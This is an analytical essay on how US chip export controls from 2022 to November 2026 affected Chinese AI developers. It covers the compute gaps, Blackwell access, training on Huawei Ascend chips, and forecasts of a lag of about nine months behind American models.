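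A May 2026 essay in the newsletter Exponential View argues that American export controls forced Chinese developers to become more efficient and made them tougher competitors, according to PulseAugur's *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls*. Its main comparison, as summarised in AgentWiki's *Chinese Training Compute (End 2025) vs US Training Compute (Mid-2023)*, is that Chinese laboratories had about as much training compute at the end of 2025 as American ones had in mid-2023. This put them 30 months behind in compute, although they were only months behind in capability.

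Much of that difference would exist even if both countries were equally efficient, because a Chinese developer training a model in late 2025 could use methods developed in the two and a half years since US developers trained with similar compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 30-month lag corresponds to a 32-fold compute gap. If efficiency also grows threefold to tenfold a year for everyone, the predicted capability lag is 11 to 17 months. To trail by only seven months, Chinese developers would need an additional advantage of about four to seven times, from better methods, distillation or both.

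This is a serious argument if the 32-fold gap is right. With the tenfold gap that Pilz and Khan project for 2026, the same calculation leaves an advantage of only 1.2 to 2.3 times, which distillation alone could plausibly explain.

Prices are weaker evidence of efficiency because a low price can also reflect thin profit margins. Azeem Azhar, who runs Exponential View, described DeepSeek V4 as slightly worse than GPT-5.4 but about four times cheaper, according to 4o4 AI. However, CAISI's tests placed V4-Pro much further behind than DeepSeek's own results did.

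There is also little sign that high efficiency is specific to China. Mertens and colleagues found no clear pattern by country, and the startup that reported matching V4-Pro's pretrained version with a fiftieth of the compute is American. Lambert thinks scarcity has probably made Chinese developers slightly more efficient, but he calls the claim of a substantial advantage "misleading", partly because Chinese developers put more effort into benchmark scores.

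A lasting advantage would have to come from something rivals can't easily copy, such as engineers' experience with limited hardware. It might also come from commercial pressure to keep costs down, which would remain even if Chinese developers could buy all the chips they wanted. Fortune (2026) describes a Chinese software market about a quarter the size of America's, where lower salaries limit what customers will pay to automate work.

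## What happened when access to chips changed

If a chip shortage holds Chinese developers back, or drives them to become more efficient, the effect should show when the supply changes. The US government has changed its rules on chip exports to China six times since October 2022. Each change altered which chips Chinese companies could get, so researchers can treat it as an imperfect natural experiment and compare the models released before and after.

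### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first controls came in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. The rule restricted chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast links to other chips, such as the A100 and H100. The A800 and H800 had slower links, so they stayed legal to export for another year.

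The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route from November 17, 2023. Fast chips now needed a licence regardless of how quickly they could exchange data with other chips, which ruled out the A800 and H800 but not the much slower H20. The controls also applied to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China. These companies could not buy restricted chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, for example, but could still rent them there from someone else.

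In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20 too. In July it said it would grant them, but by then Chinese regulators were starting to oppose the chip.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the H200 decision a formal rule. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse licences for chips like the H200. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip's memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillion operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200's TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16), while the B200's is 36,000 (2,250 × 16).

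Under the policy's conditions, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples in the US. The relaxed policy covered only exports from the US itself, so H200s made in Taiwan had to pass through the US first. License applications for exports to Chinese companies' sites in other countries still faced a presumption of denial.

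| Date | Change | Nvidia chips China could buy legally | Chinese models released before the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips with high speed and fast links | A800, H800 | Alibaba's first Qwen models |
| October 2023 | Link speed no longer matters | H20 | DeepSeek-V2, V3 and R1 |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | None without a licence | Kimi K2 |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | H20, until Chinese regulators blocked it | Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
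| January 2026 | H200 licences considered case by case | H200, in small numbers | DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | None in practice, since Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 | GLM-5.4 so far |

The table shows no obvious slowdown after any of the changes. But the models in the last column mostly did not depend on the chips listed beside them. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s 13 months or less before releasing it, when no American company could sell it more of them. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 show signs of Blackwell chips, which the US never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

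### The limit on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced US chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case.

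Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or 70% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The same chips would need about 15 months to complete Kimi K3's pretraining, which has a central estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold therefore allows experiments and small models but not a competitive flagship.

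A company could try to rent just under the limit at each of many data centres. The rule counts data centres as one if their operators network them to share work as a single system, which would cover a pretraining run spread across sites. The rule may be harder to apply to inference, or to RL, where separate sites can generate attempts without being closely connected.

ByteDance benefits from an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a user. The bureau considers these systems a smaller security threat. The same chips can train language models, so enforcing the exemption requires checking what customers use them for.

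The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Data centres already supplying Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

Companies reacted before that deadline. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳威睿, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, and a report in The Information that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell computing power in Indonesia. At an assumed $4.60 per chip-hour, or 2.3 times the $2 commonly assumed for an H800, $150 million would have paid for about 3,700 Blackwells for a year. K3's pretraining probably needed 2,000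 to 3,000 for a few months, so the lost deal was large enough to matter for K3's successor.

### Did models improve on Blackwell chips?

Moonshot moved from Hopper to Blackwell chips between Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. K3 was a large advance. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it probably the most capable Chinese model. Cornelißen cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3's development.

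Moonshot's distance from the American frontier barely changed, though. K2 Thinking, from the company's Hopper period, was about four months behind on the ECI, and K3 was about five. American models improved quickly between the two releases, so Moonshot may have needed the better chips just to keep pace.

Other developers' results don't follow the hardware closely either. MiniMax's M3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro both match Blackwell chips, while Zhipu's newest readable models still match Hopper. Yet on the ECI, M3 scored about four points below Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro about three points below. An updated version of V4-Pro in August then raised its score by six points in less than four months. If that version was the same model with further training, as the name suggests, changes in training after the move to Blackwell raised the score by more than the original gap between V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

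The same operations produce much the same model on a B300 as on the earlier chips, but a B300 does about 2.3 times as many per second at 16-bit, and its larger memory helps with RL. The move to Blackwell should therefore help only as far as a developer uses the extra speed to train longer, run more experiments or generate more attempts. Moonshot used roughly three to seven times as much pretraining compute for K3 as for K2. Faster chips alone would not provide that much with the same number of chips and training time, so Moonshot must also have used more chips, trained for longer or achieved higher utilization.

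A cleaner test would compare two models from one developer, trained with the same data and methods, one with the compute available from a given number of Hopper chips and the other with the compute available from the same number of Blackwells. No developer has published such a comparison. The 2026 models do show that access to Blackwells was not enough to put a developer near the frontier, and that Zhipu beat some of the developers that had Blackwells without having access to them itself.

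### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei has shown that its chips can complete a large training run. In April 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. All the parameters are active for every token, so training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro a year later. In May 2025 Huawei reported 30% utilization for a mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascends, close to the 33% that DeepSeek achieved with V3 by the 16-bit calculation.

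The resulting model was less impressive than the training run. Huawei described Pangu Ultra as competitive with DeepSeek-R1, which had come out three months earlier and used less than half as much compute. R1 probably needed less compute because it activates only a small part of its parameters for each token, a design choice that has little to do with who made the chips.

Huawei also had an advantage its customers lack, because it employs the people who write the Ascend software. DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Ascends failed even with Huawei's engineers on site. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the attempt, that the failure had delayed the model's release, which was planned for May, and that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia chips for training while still using Ascends for inference. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, did not appear until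 April 2026. The failed run probably set the company back by months, though outsiders can't tell how much of the wait had other causes.

Zhipu has had more limited success. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Image generators are usually far smaller than leading language models and put less strain on the network between chips. Zhipu's language models still matched Nvidia's.

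Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is a better test because it is a large language model from a company that doesn't make chips. Its weights lack an Nvidia pattern, which supports Meituan's statement that it used only specialised AI chips. This doesn't prove the statement, because a developer could create the starting values on ordinary processors, then train on Nvidia chips without leaving the pattern. The term "specialised AI chips" fits Huawei's Ascends and other Chinese designs, but it would also fit Google's chips.

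Even a confirmed success in training a model on Huawei's Ascend chips would not show that China could do without foreign suppliers, because some of those chips, such as the 910C, relied on foreign processor dies and memory. It would show that Chinese engineers can design usable hardware and software, but not that Chinese factories can make enough of the chips.

The evidence so far suggests that Chinese chips are good enough for large training runs if the engineers know them well, but risky otherwise. That may change quickly under pressure. According to 陳威睿's account of a Reuters report, Moonshot plans to discuss training on Chinese chips, although a person familiar with the company said computing power inside China could not make up for losing foreign rentals.

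### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Export controls on chip sales don't affect the chips a company already has. In 2023, when companies asked for more notice of new rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that delaying the 2022 controls by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile components for supercomputers. Chinese companies did stockpile both chips and the memory needed to make them.

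Those stocks can delay a rule's effects by more than a year. People who judged the October 2023 rule by R1 were mostly judging how well DeepSeek used chips bought before the rule. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, part of the cause may be the end of H20 sales in 2025 rather than anything the government did in November 2026.

The new rule will probably also take effect gradually. In addition to the 90 days for existing suppliers, the bureau's guidance allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

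Smuggling and rental weaken the comparison further, as if people in a clinical trial's control group kept finding ways to take the drug. Suppose a rule cuts legal sales to zero, but a developer replaces half of them with rented chips and keeps releasing good models. Those models show that the rule didn't fully cut off access, but they are little evidence of how the developer would have done without the chips.

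Methods also changed at the same time. Reasoning models arrived after October 2023 and let DeepSeek improve V3 greatly with little extra compute. A researcher who looked only at dates might conclude that losing the H800 had helped. The November 2026 rule came just as Anthropic and OpenAI were making distillation harder, so Chinese developers' access to chips and to teacher models became more restricted at once.

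### The dispute over whether controls work

Lennart Heim, who wrote RAND's 2025 commentary on the gap, argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry before they stop any single training run. A country short of chips will protect its best runs and cut back elsewhere. On this view, a shortage would appear last in the score of the best Chinese model, so a good model from DeepSeek or Moonshot is weak evidence that the controls have failed.

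Chinese executives' complaints that daily demand uses up their compute fit this argument. The number of strong Chinese developers fits it less well. Five had models within a year of the American frontier in the summer of 2026, so the industry doesn't look like it has room for only one or two. The argument is also hard to test with benchmarks, since it predicts good scores for a long time whether or not the controls work. Data on how many people Chinese companies can serve, and at what speed and price, would test it better.

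Critics answer that export controls give China's chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have. In a public comment on the 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would take the place of American ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make over seven times as many Ascend chips in 2026 as it made 910Bs in 2024, which is the kind of growth the critics predicted.

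It is harder to know how much of that growth the controls caused. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and Chinese regulators blocked the H20 after Washington had agreed to license it. They evidently wanted companies to buy Chinese chips even when American ones were available. The critics can reply that Beijing had by then learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers, and that loosening them later couldn't reverse this, which also fits the order of events.

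Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes the commercial version of this argument. He called the controls a failure in May 2025 and has argued that the US is better off if Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software than if they learn to do without them. He also thinks the hardware gap will be short-lived, and said in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia would profit from the policy he recommends, but his point about software is plausible, because a developer that has rewritten its training code for Huawei's Ascend chips has less reason to return to Nvidia.

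His view of the hardware is hard to reconcile with the production estimates. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese memory, to produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Even if Chinese chip designs improve rapidly, Chinese developers could still have far fewer chips. There is also little support for the claim that scarcity has given those developers a lasting efficiency advantage, since rivals soon copy the methods they publish.

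The two sides often argue about different periods. Selling H200s in 2026 would have given Chinese developers more compute immediately, while any benefit to the US from slowing Huawei would come years later and depend on Beijing allowing the purchases. People who expect the next two or three years of AI development to be decisive have good reason to prefer tight controls, while those who expect a competition lasting decades have more reason to worry that controls help Huawei grow.

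### The forecast of a nine-month lag

The forecasts after the November rule were gloomy for China. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* blamed the rule and the American developers' clampdown together. Ahmed put the possible lag at up to nine months and added the state of China's own chip technology to the list of pressures. The most specific predictions, from people familiar with the companies, appeared in the Reuters report that 陳威睿 summarises:

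- **Zhipu:** GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, missed its planned November release and could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.
- **Moonshot:** the time between major models could grow from six months to a year or more if the company loses its foreign computing power. Kimi K4 might then arrive in mid-2027.

Neither company commented. The rule could not have caused GLM-5.5 to miss its November release, because it took effect only on November 19 and gave existing suppliers 90 days. One source attributed the delay partly to defences against distillation, which were becoming "more and more effective". On November 23, Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of about 750 billion parameters. Zhipu claimed that a new design made GLM-5.4 comparable to models three or four times as large.

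A lag of nine months is about what simple arithmetic would predict. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that rented chips supply about 36% of China's compute, so losing all of them would make the gap with the US about 1.6 times as large. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency twofold to tenfold, the larger gap adds roughly 1.5 to 2.5 months to the lag. Adding that to the earlier average of seven months gives about nine. The calculation treats every developer alike, so it probably understates the effect on Moonshot, which prefers foreign suppliers, and overstates it for companies with large stocks of their own chips.

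Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release. A model that is five months behind when it is released will be 11 months behind six months later if American models keep improving and nothing replaces it, for an average lag of eight months. With a year between models, the average rises to 11 months. Intermediate versions such as K3.1 Pro and releases from other Chinese developers would reduce the effect on China's overall lag.

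To confirm the forecast, the best available Chinese model would have to trail by about nine months on average for roughly half a year, starting after February 2027. A single late model would not be enough, because lags on the ECI ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and 2025, and MiniMax-M3 was already more than nine months behind when it came out. Forecasters should also choose the counting method in advance, because the two methods gave averages for 2026 more than a month apart.

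Differences between developers would be more informative than the average. If Moonshot falls behind but companies that rely on chips in China do not, the rental limit is the likely cause. If they all fall behind, the better explanation may be the defences against distillation or faster progress in the US. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and how well that works will help to distinguish between those two explanations.

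The forecast would look wrong if K4 appeared early in 2027 about five months behind the frontier, but what that showed about the controls would depend on which chips Moonshot had used. Moonshot has reportedly increased its rentals in Europe, where the same threshold applies, and the bureau could grant licences. If K4's weights matched Blackwell chips again, the supply had probably continued. A K4 trained on Ascends and only five months behind would be much stronger evidence that the controls had stopped working.
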